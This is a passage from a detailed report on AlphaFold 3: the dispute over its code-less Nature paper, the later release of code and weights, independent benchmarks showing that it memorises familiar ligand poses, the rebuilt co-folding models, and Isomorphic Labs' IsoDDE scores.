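Readers could partly check one result. Abramson and colleagues published their predictions for the PoseBusters set, and the experimental structures and scoring program were public, so anyone could recompute the success rate. This would expose a scoring mistake, but it could not show that the model had made the predictions without having seen the answers, which were public before the test. DeepMind said it had trained a separate version for this test on structures released up to September 2019, and readers had to trust that claim. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, had been tested blind at CASP14.

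DeepMind gave a commercial reason for the restrictions. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told *Nature*'s news reporters that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as The Decoder (2024) reported. All but three of the paper's authors declared commercial interests in the work, and their employers had filed provisional patent applications.

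### The drugs that the server would not accept

The daily limit slowed testing, but the server made it impossible to test the paper's most valuable claim, because users could not enter their own ligands. They had to choose from a fixed list of biological molecules that did not include new drug candidates.

Without that restriction, independent tests would have been easy. Many laboratories have unpublished experimental structures of a new compound bound to its target. They could have entered the protein's sequence and the compound, then compared the prediction with their own structure. Each comparison would have been a small blind test, like a CASP with one protein, and would have required neither code nor weights. Together, a few dozen laboratories could have produced a fair estimate of how well AlphaFold 3 performs on new drugs.

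DeepMind's own figures suggest that outsiders had good reason to ask. In the October note, the company sorted recent structures by how closely the protein and the ligand resembled those in the training data, and reported these success rates for the cases with good experimental data:

| | Familiar ligand | New ligand |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar protein | 75% (536 groups of similar proteins) | 57% (50 groups) |
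| New protein | 77% (114 groups) | 50% (4 groups) |

The model seems to have performed well on new proteins and less well on new ligands, although there were too few new ligands to be sure. Chemists designing drugs mostly work with new ligands, often on well-studied proteins. The 57%, though based on only 50 groups, is therefore probably closer to what they could expect than the headline figure.

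The examples in the paper do not settle the question either, because DeepMind chose them. One, a cancer drug in clinical trials called LGK974, appears in both documents. Its predicted position was off by 0.39 ångströms in October and by 1.00 in May. For an inhibitor of another protein, the error fell from 0.85 to 0.37. All four predictions are good. The differences could come from changes to the model or from a different random start, and nobody outside the companies could find out which.

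### Nature's rules and the reviewer who asked for the code

In early 2018, *Nature* announced that when code was central to a paper, editors would ask reviewers to examine it, case by case (Scientifically Sound, *Preparing computer code for peer-review*, 2019). The form that DeepMind filled in for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 required authors to let editors and reviewers see such code. On 29 February 2024, ten weeks before the AlphaFold 3 paper, the publishing network UKSG (2024) reported that *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, was promoting code sharing across all its journals. Erika Pastrana, an editorial director there, put code sharing "at the centre of the open science movement".

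Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, has different rules for sharing code with readers and with reviewers. *Our Code Policy*, an undated page on its site, strongly encourages authors to make new code public, while noting that this is not always possible, for example when the code would reveal private patient data. *Nature*'s own policy was worded more strictly. *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an Undark opinion piece by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, quotes it as requiring authors to make code and data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Springer Nature also states that reviewers are entitled to ask for the code when they need it to judge a paper, and that the *Nature* journals require authors to submit it.

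Dunbrack was one of three reviewers named in the AlphaFold 3 paper. According to the open letter he co-wrote, he repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He told GEN that he had warned *Nature*'s editors that "publishing the paper without code would be a mistake". The editors did not send him the revised version, although he contacted them several times, so he did not know before publication how DeepMind had answered his objections.

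*Nature* could argue that it had followed its rules on public release, which left the editors some discretion. That argument is much weaker for peer review, where Springer Nature's page mentions no exceptions. There was also no obvious practical obstacle to giving reviewers access, since they work in confidence. DeepMind could have given three people a private copy of the program, or a version of the server that wasn't restricted to a list of ligands, at little risk to Isomorphic Labs' business.

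### The open letter

Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco told GEN that there were "emails flying" among structural biologists within an hour of publication. Within three days she, Dunbrack and eight others posted their letter, and they submitted it to *Nature* on 14 May.

Wankowicz and colleagues argued that the missing code had compromised peer review, that ten predictions a day were too few to verify the paper's broad claims, and that users could not test the claim about drug-like molecules at all. Pseudocode was a poor substitute because turning it into a program would take months, and a group that did so would have trouble checking the result when it could compare its copy with the original only through the server. The OpenFold group, by contrast, had been able to check its version of AlphaFold 2 directly against DeepMind's code.

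The letter also accused the journal of unfairness. It accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to their using the prestige of an academic paper for results that nobody could reproduce or build on. It said that a journal that does not enforce its written policy on code shows that it applies the policy "inequitably".

Dunbrack and Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold project, told GEN that without the code, other groups could not build easier-to-use servers for AlphaFold 3 or adapt it to special kinds of protein, as they had with AlphaFold 2. Without the weights, AlQuraishi said, nobody could study when the model fails and what it has learned.

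About 50 people had endorsed the letter by 11 May, more than 500 by the time DeepMind responded a few days later, and more than 1,000 by 28 May. They included Martin Steinegger, who had co-written the AlphaFold 2 paper, and employees of the drug companies GSK, Bayer and Moderna.

Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* drew a comment from a reader who found the complaint ridiculous, since Google was letting everyone use the model for free and a dozen students could log in and run 7,000 structures a month. That figure is right for the later limit of 20 structures a day per student, and the reader has a point about scale, but none of those students could have entered a new drug.

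### Nature's defence

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied through Retraction Watch that the journal has a long-standing policy of making data and code available "upon reasonable request", but accepts that authors sometimes cannot share them openly. She said the editors consider many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". When authors cannot share data or code openly, the editors work with them on alternatives that support reproducibility, such as pseudocode, which the reviewers also receive.

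Skipper's reply partly answers the complaint about peer review, because the reviewers did get pseudocode. An expert can tell from good pseudocode whether a method makes sense and is completely described, but needs the program itself to check the published results or try it on a familiar protein. Dunbrack evidently did not think the pseudocode was enough.

Skipper's mention of biosecurity also fits poorly with what DeepMind said. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk, according to GEN. Skipper said only that the journal takes biosecurity into account, not that it had decided this case. But DeepMind had given a commercial reason for withholding the code, and she did not include commercial interests among the factors she listed.

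The journal made a broader argument on 22 May in an editorial titled "AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?". According to GEN and Undark, the editors wrote that the private sector funds most of the world's research and that most of its results never appear in peer-reviewed journals. They argued that journals should therefore work with companies to get their scientists to submit papers, which helps spread knowledge and lets others verify it. They also pointed out that the journal's policy lets them decide whether authors must release all their code, and called the case an "opportunity for conversation".

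### A journal paper or a company announcement

Critics and editors agreed that DeepMind had no duty to publish anything, but disagreed about whether a partial account belongs in a scientific journal. Wankowicz and colleagues thought this level of disclosure suited a company website. Johnson suggested posting the work on a preprint server until DeepMind had released everything needed to reproduce the results, or just writing a blog post. Anshul Kundaje, a computational biologist at Stanford University, considered the *Nature* paper an advertisement, "at best a white paper".

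The best evidence for *Nature*'s side is the difference between the October note and the May paper. Both report similar results from versions of the same model, but only the paper, with its supplement, explains the network, the diffusion module and the training in enough detail for someone to rebuild them, and discusses the model's failures at length. AlQuraishi's group began to reproduce AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode within weeks, which nobody could have done from the October note. If companies published only announcements, academics would have much less to work with, as happened when Isomorphic Labs announced its next model in 2026. AlQuraishi called that model a major advance but told Scientific American that "we know nothing of the details".

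DeepMind may not have needed a journal to disclose this much. It had described AlphaFold-Multimer in a preprint and released the code, so it could have posted the AlphaFold 3 paper as a preprint too, with the same pseudocode. But the pseudocode appeared with the journal paper and not with the preview. *Nature* may well be why DeepMind wrote it, since companies want the prestige of a *Nature* paper and expect to give something in return.

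James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, a co-author of the letter, objected to this exchange. He told GEN that companies want the journal's "stamp" of approval, and that the editorial had shown how easily the journal "bends" to corporate interests. The independent experts who reviewed the paper had examined a description of the program and the company's own test results, whereas readers who see a paper in *Nature* will assume that such experts have examined the evidence. The sentence about the missing code was plain, but few readers outside the field would realise how much it meant.

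AlQuraishi had the more practical worry that the exception would lower standards for everyone. He saw a double standard in which *Nature* expects code from academics but excuses companies. Surveys of other journals suggest that academics often withhold code without consequences too, so the double standard is smaller in practice than on paper. But most of those academics failed to do what the journal asked, whereas *Nature*'s editors knew that DeepMind's code was missing, heard a reviewer's objection, and approved the paper anyway. Another company could now cite that decision when it negotiates with a journal.

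There were also options between publishing without code and not publishing, though both sides tended to treat the choice as all or nothing. Johnson pointed to AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations, which the company had published in *Science* in September 2023 with its source code but without the weights. *Nature* could have asked for the same, or for a full release restricted to academics, under the kind of licence that Rosetta and other university programs had used for years. It could also have accepted the paper on condition that DeepMind release the code by a fixed date.

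If *Nature* had insisted on the code, DeepMind could have taken the paper to another journal or published it only on its own website, and it is impossible to know whether it would have. Publishing the paper without the code was better for science than leaving the model to a blog post, but the company's response to the letter suggests that *Nature* could probably have got both.

### The promise of code, and the rules since

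A few days after publication, Kohli and Max Jaderberg, the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, announced on the social network X that they were working on releasing the model, "incl weights", for academic use within six months. *Nature* said it would update the paper when the code came out. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that the announcement came after they had posted the letter and collected more than 500 signatures. Given this timing, the protest probably had some effect. Johnson welcomed the promise but noted that a post on X is not binding, the deadline was far off, and the details were vague.

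DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, just in time to keep its promise. For the six months before that, readers of the paper could not run the program it described. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular graphics program that the code was for non-commercial use and that researchers had to apply for the weights. On 27 November, *Nature* published a short *Addendum*, in which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) state that DeepMind has released the inference code and give a link to it. They do not mention the weights or the training code.

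*Nature*'s written rules have changed little since. In September 2024 the journal and its sister titles began to offer authors code sharing at submission through a company called Code Ocean, according to UKSG's *Code Ocean and Springer Nature expand partnership across the Nature Portfolio* (2024). Authors put their code and data into a package that runs in a web browser, and reviewers get private access and free computing time. This makes it easier for reviewers to run unpublished code. The announcement did not mention AlphaFold 3, and some Springer Nature journals had used the service before the dispute.

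The exceptions also remain. In *Supporting open science practices*, published in July 2025, Pastrana (2025), by then vice president in charge of the *Nature* research journals, wrote that authors may have legal or ethical reasons not to share code publicly and should explain them in the paper. Pastrana also repeated that the *Nature* titles require authors to make code available to reviewers. Under this rule Dunbrack should have received the AlphaFold 3 code, but much the same rule had applied to DeepMind in 2021, and it did not help him get the code in 2024.

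One of the publisher's own journals has shown that stricter enforcement can work. *Nature Computational Science* requires code during peer review, and its editors help authors prepare it. Pastrana (2026), in *Supporting Open Code*, reports that all 205 research articles the journal had published since 2021 had shared their code publicly. This is little evidence of how a company like DeepMind would respond, because authors who do not want to share can send their work elsewhere. Pastrana also reports that when *Nature*'s publisher surveys its reviewers, about a quarter say they have looked at the code for the paper they are judging.

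## AlphaFold 3 after November 2024: restricted weights, outside tests and rebuilt models

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024 and offered academics the weights on request. Outside researchers could then test the model on any compound for the first time. They found that it usually places a ligand correctly when its training data included a similar complex, and often fails otherwise. Several teams also rebuilt the model from the published pseudocode, and the fastest finished before DeepMind released any code.

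### Code for anyone, weights for approved academics

The November release supplied most of what had been missing in May:

| Part | After 11 November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Method description | The paper and its supplement, as before |
| Input pipeline | Present, including the database searches |
| Inference code | Present |
| Weights | On request, for approved academics and other non-commercial users |
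| Training code | Missing |
| Training data | Public structures and sequences, with versions and dates, as before |
| Outputs | As before; the web server stayed open, still with a limited list of ligands |

Researchers request the AlphaFold 3 weights through a Google DeepMind form, giving an email address at their organisation and a web page that confirms the organisation exists. Google takes two or three days to decide, and the decision is at its sole discretion. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the request it was issued for, so a leaked copy could be traced to the person who received it.

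Only people working for non-commercial organisations can apply, such as universities, research institutes, charities, news organisations and government bodies. The form lists what they must not do:

- use the weights or the predicted structures in connection with any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company
- use the predicted structures to train a similar model
- share the weights outside their own organisation, or use a copy that came from anyone but Google

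They may publish, share and adapt the predictions, as long as they pass on the terms to whoever uses them next.

The ban on training affects other developers most. The OpenFold group trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions, but a team rebuilding AlphaFold 3 may not train on that model's predictions. According to *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024), the developers of two rebuilt models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, trained them on experimental structures and on predictions from AlphaFold 2, which carry no such ban.

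The universities behind Rosetta and I-TASSER sold licences to companies, but the form for requesting AlphaFold 3's weights gives companies no way to buy one. The weights are valuable to Isomorphic Labs partly because its competitors can't have them.

*Nature*'s news story about the release appeared under two headlines. Goddard copied the one with "now open source" into his message that day, and Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reproduces the story under the other. The milder "more open" was right, because DeepMind had put the code under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and software with that restriction is not open source by the standard definition. Isomorphic Labs described the release only as "for academic use".

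DeepMind later relaxed the terms for the code. By June 2026 the *AlphaFold 3* README listed the code under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, though the request form still named the old licence. The model is still not open source, so a company can use the program only with weights it has trained itself, and it would have to write the training code first.

### What a rerun can check

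Outsiders still cannot rerun the test behind the paper's best-known result, which Quanta Magazine gives as about 76% of ligands placed correctly on the PoseBusters set, against 52% for the best alternative tools. DeepMind ran that test on a version trained only on structures up to September 2019, but the weights it gives to academics were trained on structures up to September 2021, and some of the PoseBusters structures were public by then. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, drew 60 complexes from the set and found that 21 of them might be in AlphaFold 3's training data. Repeating DeepMind's test with the released weights will therefore give a partly inflated score.

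Pazienza investigated whether two people who run the same program with the same weights get the same answer. A number called the seed determines AlphaFold 3's random starting positions, and for each seed the program generates five structures and returns the top-ranked one. Pazienza kept the seed fixed and changed only the type of processor. The program returned a different one of its five structures in 18% of 300 predictions when run on two different generations of Google's AI chips, because tiny rounding differences can swap the ranking of two structures with almost equal scores.

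The practical effect was small. Changing the processor turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in 3.3% to 3.7% of cases, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. Scores on small benchmarks can still shift, however. On the 60 complexes, AlphaFold 3's success rate differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between processors, though on 72 new complexes the largest difference was 1.4 points. A gap of two or three points between models on a small test set therefore means little. Pazienza recommends that researchers report which processor they used. He also found a more precise setting that gave matching results on five types of processor almost every time, which he could not have done without the code.

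### CASP16, with the web server only

The sixteenth CASP took place in the summer of 2024, after the paper and before the code. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered AlphaFold 3 by running the contest's sequences through the web server and submitting the results. This was the first blind test of the model. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, compares its top-ranked predictions with those of other entries:

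| Type of target | AlphaFold 3 server | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single protein domains (0 to 100) | 87.1 | about 85.5 (programs based on AlphaFold 2) |
| Protein complexes (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.46 (ColabFold, with AlphaFold 2) |
| Single RNA molecules (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.51 (Vfold, the leading RNA group) |
| Complexes that include RNA or DNA (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.18 (Vfold) |

AlphaFold 3 was better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, as the paper had claimed. But MassiveFold, an entry that runs AlphaFold 2 many times and picks from the results, did about as well as AlphaFold 3. A laboratory with plenty of computing power and an AlphaFold 2 installation therefore lost little by not having AlphaFold 3's code, at least for proteins. The best groups in the contest slightly outperformed the AlphaFold 3 server, mostly because the best of their five submitted predictions were better.

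AlphaFold 3 did worse on RNA. In 72% of the 420 multi-chain RNA structures that Elofsson generated, the chains overlapped, a fault that DeepMind had acknowledged, and he had to rerun the server until he had five without overlaps. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that no entrant predicted a previously unseen natural RNA structure with a score above 0.8, and that all the leading groups relied on human experts. The AlphaFold 3 paper's claim to beat specialised RNA tools may hold for automatic programs, but it is of limited use to a biologist who needs an accurate RNA structure.

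The contest did not test AlphaFold 3 on drug-like ligands. The server did not accept the real compounds, so Elofsson entered the most similar molecule on its list, judged mainly by the number of carbon atoms, and laid the real compound over the result. He also submitted the ligands in the wrong file format, so CASP did not score them.

The CASP16 ligand assessors ran AlphaFold 3 themselves once its code was out. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) covers 229 structures of proteins with bound compounds, nearly all from drug projects at the Swiss companies Roche and Idorsia. The assessors scored how well each prediction reproduced the distances between the ligand's atoms and the protein's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of the 30 groups in the contest averaged 0.69, and AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 without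 human help.

This result strongly supports DeepMind's claim, with some qualifications. The assessors already had the answers, so the prediction was not blind, though DeepMind had fixed the training data years before. The range of proteins was also narrow. Of the 229 structures, 189 were of a single enzyme, autotaxin, and the archive already held several structures of most of the target proteins. Only one target, the protein WDR55, had no similar complex in the archive. The test shows that AlphaFold 3 can handle a long series of related compounds on a well-studied protein, a common task in drug discovery, but it provides very little evidence about unfamiliar targets.

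### Ligands unlike the training data

A group at the University of Basel built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to test AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar complexes (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*). It contains 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand structures made public after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3 and for three of the models that other teams built on its design, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. These are called co-folding models because they predict the protein and the ligand together.

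For each test case, the group searched the entire archive up to the cut-off for the most similar complex. It scored similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying how much of the binding pocket matches by how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features when they sit in it. A training example therefore counts as similar only if a similar ligand sits in a similar pocket in a similar position.

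The group gave all four models the same alignments and had each produce 25 structures per case, from five random starts. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was less than 2 ångströms from its real position and its distances to the protein's atoms scored above 0.8. All four models did well on cases that resembled their training data and steadily worse as the resemblance fell. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate than the others but declined in the same way.

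*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3's top-ranked prediction was right for 26 of the 90 ligands (28.9%) in the hardest part of the benchmark, where similarity is below 20. *Pearl* (2025) gives AlphaFold 3 a success rate of 74.4% on the whole benchmark, using a different count that takes physical plausibility into account. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large to be an effect of the scoring.

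Škrinjar and colleagues call this memorisation, and several of their tests rule out simpler explanations. A conventional docking program, given the real structure of each protein, placed the ligand about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar cases were not simply harder. AlphaFold 3 modelled the binding pocket well in 92% of cases, and most of the failures were in how the ligand sat within it, so finding the wrong pocket or mispredicting the protein does not explain the pattern either. The most telling test placed the ligand without a neural network. The group took the most similar training complex, used it as a template to model the new protein, and copied the old ligand's position for the new one. On familiar cases this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

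More training data of the same kind did not help much either. Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than its predecessor, Boltz-1. More of the test cases resembled something in its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on those that did not. The models did somewhat better on molecules that occur in many structures, such as cofactors (small molecules that help enzymes work) and relatives of the amino acids, even in unfamiliar settings. Drug candidates rarely have that advantage, because few have been crystallised with more than one protein.

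DeepMind's headline figure in the 2024 paper came from PoseBusters, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that set have a similarity above 50 to the training data. The figure was probably accurate for the set, but the set was easy. In its own validation, DeepMind tried to identify new cases with cut-offs of 40% for similarity between protein sequences and 85% for chemical similarity between ligands. The Basel group showed that these cut-offs miss many cases in which a similar ligand binds in almost the same way. If the company sorted its October 2023 results by the same rules, even its 57% success rate for new ligands on familiar proteins included some cases that weren't really new. Of the four teams whose models the group tested, only Protenix's had listed memorisation as a likely limitation.

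The confidence scores were also a poor guide to which of the 25 structures was best, and the top-ranked one was usually not much better than one picked at random. Many structures broke basic rules of chemistry. Across the four models, 23.4% placed atoms of the ligand and the protein impossibly close together, and 16% gave the ligand the wrong handedness. DeepMind's figure for wrong handedness on PoseBusters was 4.4%, but it comes from a different model and test set, and for some of the Basel cases the input did not specify the handedness, so the model had no way to determine it. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers the atoms towards physically possible positions during the diffusion steps, removed most of these errors without retraining. In a case study in *PoseX* (2025), it was the only co-folding model that got the handedness right.

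*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports a more favourable result for one enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its real position in 94% of cases, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program that was given a real structure of the enzyme. The researchers concluded that co-folding can accurately predict the poses of ligands unlike those in the training data. On a stricter measure, the position of each atom, AlphaFold 3's errors clustered around 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, so a fair number of ligands were in the right place but had their atoms wrongly positioned.

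The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Mac1 study defined novelty by the ligand's chemistry, while the Basel benchmark defines it by the ligand's position in the pocket. A chemically new compound can still bind as earlier compounds did, and a model that reproduces familiar positions will then predict its position correctly. This is often the case when chemists are improving a known series of compounds. AlphaFold 3 is most likely to mislead chemists who are looking for a new way to bind a protein.

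### Altered binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill, also in Basel, tested what a model predicts when the reason for binding is removed. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's pocket hold ATP, which has a strong negative charge, in place. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP almost perfectly, with an error of 0.2 ångströms.

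They then changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways. The first version replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling and should fill the pocket completely. The third replaced each amino acid with one as different as possible in size and polarity. The four models tested, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom (an academic model for mixtures of molecules), mostly still placed the ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

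CDK2 was in the training data, so the group repeated the experiment on another enzyme, MEK1, using a structure that was not in any of the models' training data. All except RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which had failed on the unaltered protein, put the ligand in nearly the same position every time. The group also tested only AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard test set. When its prediction for the unaltered protein was correct, it left the ligand in the same place more than half the time after each type of change. Among its confident predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the ligand in the original position after the pocket was disrupted. AlphaFold 3 had probably been trained on most of these complexes, given their age.

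Some of these ligands might really stay in place. The group checked this for CDK2 with physical simulations, which estimate how much of the time the ligand remains bound. The estimate was 61% for the natural enzyme, 42% for the glycine version and zero for the other two versions, so the models' prediction was not absurd for the glycine version.

AlphaFold 3 responded more to changes in the ligand, but still too weakly. As the group blocked, one by one, the points where a sugar forms hydrogen bonds with its protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket but kept it nearby. When the group replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 shifted the molecule only after the last positive charge was added, and then only partly.

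Masters and colleagues offer the explanation that a protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives in the sequence databases, so the alignment that the network receives hardly changes. AlphaFold 3 evidently relies on the alignment enough to identify the protein and put its usual ligand in the usual place. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar insensitivity to altered sequences in predictions of protein folding.

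DeepMind never claimed that AlphaFold 3 could tell whether a ligand binds, and a program that has to put the ligand somewhere will naturally put it in a known pocket. But the experiments show how far the accuracy figures can be trusted outside the test conditions. A chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will make a protein resistant to a drug could get a confident prediction that still shows the drug in place.

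### The rebuilt models

By the day DeepMind released its code, several companies had already published tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s story. The main ones, with those that followed, are:

| Model | Maker and first release | Licence | Training code and data | Accuracy beside AlphaFold 3 |
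|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu, August 2024 | Non-commercial | Not released | Close, in Baidu's own tests |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, then Apache 2.0 | Not released | Pocket modelled well in 90% of Runs N' Poses cases (AlphaFold 3: 92%) |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), November 2024 | MIT | Released | Same measure: 91% (92%) |
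| Protenix | ByteDance, November 2024 | Non-commercial at first, then Apache 2.0 | Released | Same measure: 91% (92%); 21.1% of the 90 least familiar ligands correct (28.9%) |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and the drug company Recursion, June 2025 | MIT | Announced with the model | Ligand in the right area in 93% of Mac1 cases (94%) |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium, preview in October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Promised for a later version | Not yet equal for all types of molecule, by its developers' account |

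The pocket figures from Škrinjar and colleagues mainly show that every model predicts the protein correctly. The differences are larger for ligands. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead of Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on the benchmark. It also failed less often, producing predictions for 2,409 of the 2,600 complexes, compared with 2,323 for Protenix, 2,292 for Chai-1 and 2,139 for Boltz-1. The CASP16 assessors also found AlphaFold 3 particularly strong when they looked for a model to compare with the contest entries.

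AlphaFold 3 has since lost its lead, at least on familiar complexes. In *Pearl*'s comparison on Runs N' Poses, Boltz-1x scored 74.3%, level with AlphaFold 3's 74.4%, and Pearl scored 85.2%. Pearl is a commercial model and its developers ran the comparison, so outsiders have about as much reason for caution as they had with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. In the test on the 90 least familiar ligands, two newer models did no better than AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 got 27.8% right, one ligand fewer than AlphaFold 3, and OpenDDE got 15.6%. No model in that test reached 30%, which suggests that memorisation comes from the models' shared design and data and has little to do with DeepMind's particular weights.

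Comparisons like these are difficult because developers don't all define their training data in the same way. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 complexes from Runs N' Poses because laboratories had deposited them before the cut-off date, although the archive published them afterwards. A model whose developers selected structures by deposit date could have trained on them. Boltz-2's later cut-off causes the same problem on a larger scale, so Škrinjar and colleagues could compare it with Boltz-1 only on the 1,028 complexes that appeared after June 2023. When developers release their training data, anyone can check whether it includes a test case.

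The rebuilt models also allow uses that AlphaFold 3 does not. A company can run Chai-1, Boltz or Protenix on its own drug candidates, and with the training code for Boltz-1 or Protenix it can train the model further on its own unpublished structures. Nobody outside DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs can train AlphaFold 3 in this way. That may prove the most valuable difference, if Škrinjar and colleagues are right that the shortage of data is a main cause of memorisation. They point out that drug companies hold large numbers of unpublished complexes and suggest ways to train on them without revealing them. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five companies are training OpenFold3 together on their private data, through a platform run by the Berlin firm Apheris that keeps each company's structures secret from the others.

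### How far the pseudocode went

In their May 2024 letter, Wankowicz and colleagues correctly predicted that rebuilding AlphaFold 3 would take months. Baidu took less than four months to publish HelixFold3, Chai Discovery took about four to publish its model, and the MIT group took six. Each period includes both writing and training the network. OpenFold took 17 months to reach a preview.

The letter also raised the difficulty of checking a copy through the server, but this mattered less because the rebuilders mostly didn't try to make an exact copy. They tested their models on public benchmarks, mainly PoseBusters, where Chai Discovery reported 77% against DeepMind's 76%. Similar scores show that a model works about as well as the original, but not that it works in the same way. The OpenFold group's part-by-part comparison with AlphaFold 2 had been a much stricter test.

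The pseudocode also had faults. ByteDance's team said it had corrected typographical errors and settled several ambiguous steps in writing Protenix. The MIT group reordered the operations in the part of the network that processes the alignment, because in the published order the last update to the alignment never reaches the table of pairs and so has no effect. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that published a partial rebuild in 2024, questioned a formula that sets how much each noise level counts during training. The AlphaFold 3 supplement adds two quantities that earlier work on diffusion models multiplies.

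After November 2024, developers could settle some of these questions by reading DeepMind's inference code, though the licence at the time did not allow them to copy it into a program for commercial use. But the noise formula matters only in training, and DeepMind has not released the training code, so outsiders can compare the two versions by experiment but can't find out which one produced AlphaFold 3.

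The pseudocode in the supplement was good enough that none of its faults stopped a competent team. Computing power was the greater obstacle. The MIT group trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps, compared with nearly 150,000 for AlphaFold 3, and estimated that DeepMind had used about four times as much computing. Even a quarter of that amount is beyond most university laboratories. The successful rebuilders were two of China's largest technology companies, a venture-funded start-up, a well-connected group at MIT and a consortium with drug companies as members. The structural biologists who signed the letter had to wait for one of these teams or DeepMind to release a model.

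Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Some members had left Google, and others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or other projects, many of them more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold server and database remain available. John Moult of CASP did not expect the break-up to do much harm, "because other people are now doing it, too".

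## Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine: results without a method

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design engine, IsoDDE, and said it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of ligand prediction. The company published the engine's scores but did not explain how it works or give outsiders a way to use it. Ten months later, other scientists still had only the company's own figures to judge it by.

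### A drug company inside Alphabet

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and is the chief executive of both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. Isomorphic is based in London and has offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Lausanne.

The company develops its own drugs for cancer and immune diseases, and also works for larger drug companies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), it signed its first two deals in 2024, with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, with substantial further payments if the research meets agreed milestones. Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson signed one covering several targets and types of medicine in January 2026.

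Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025. It announced another $2.1 billion on 12 May 2026, in a round led by Thrive Capital (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), and $5 billion more on 17 November, in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Alphabet invested in both 2026 rounds. More than nine-tenths of the $7.7 billion total came after the IsoDDE announcement. In November the company said it would use the money to scale its "proprietary drug design engine", so publishing the method would give away part of what the investors had paid for.

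### The scores

Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented IsoDDE in a blog post as a single system for several tasks in drug design, and called the results a glimpse of some of its capabilities. A 27-page technical report gave the details. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of the report, lists these scores:

| Task | Benchmark | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
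| Placing a ligand, least familiar cases | Runs N' Poses | 50% correct | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Placing a ligand | FoldBench | 76.0% correct | 64.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Antibody bound to its target | FoldBench | 75.6% correct | 47.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
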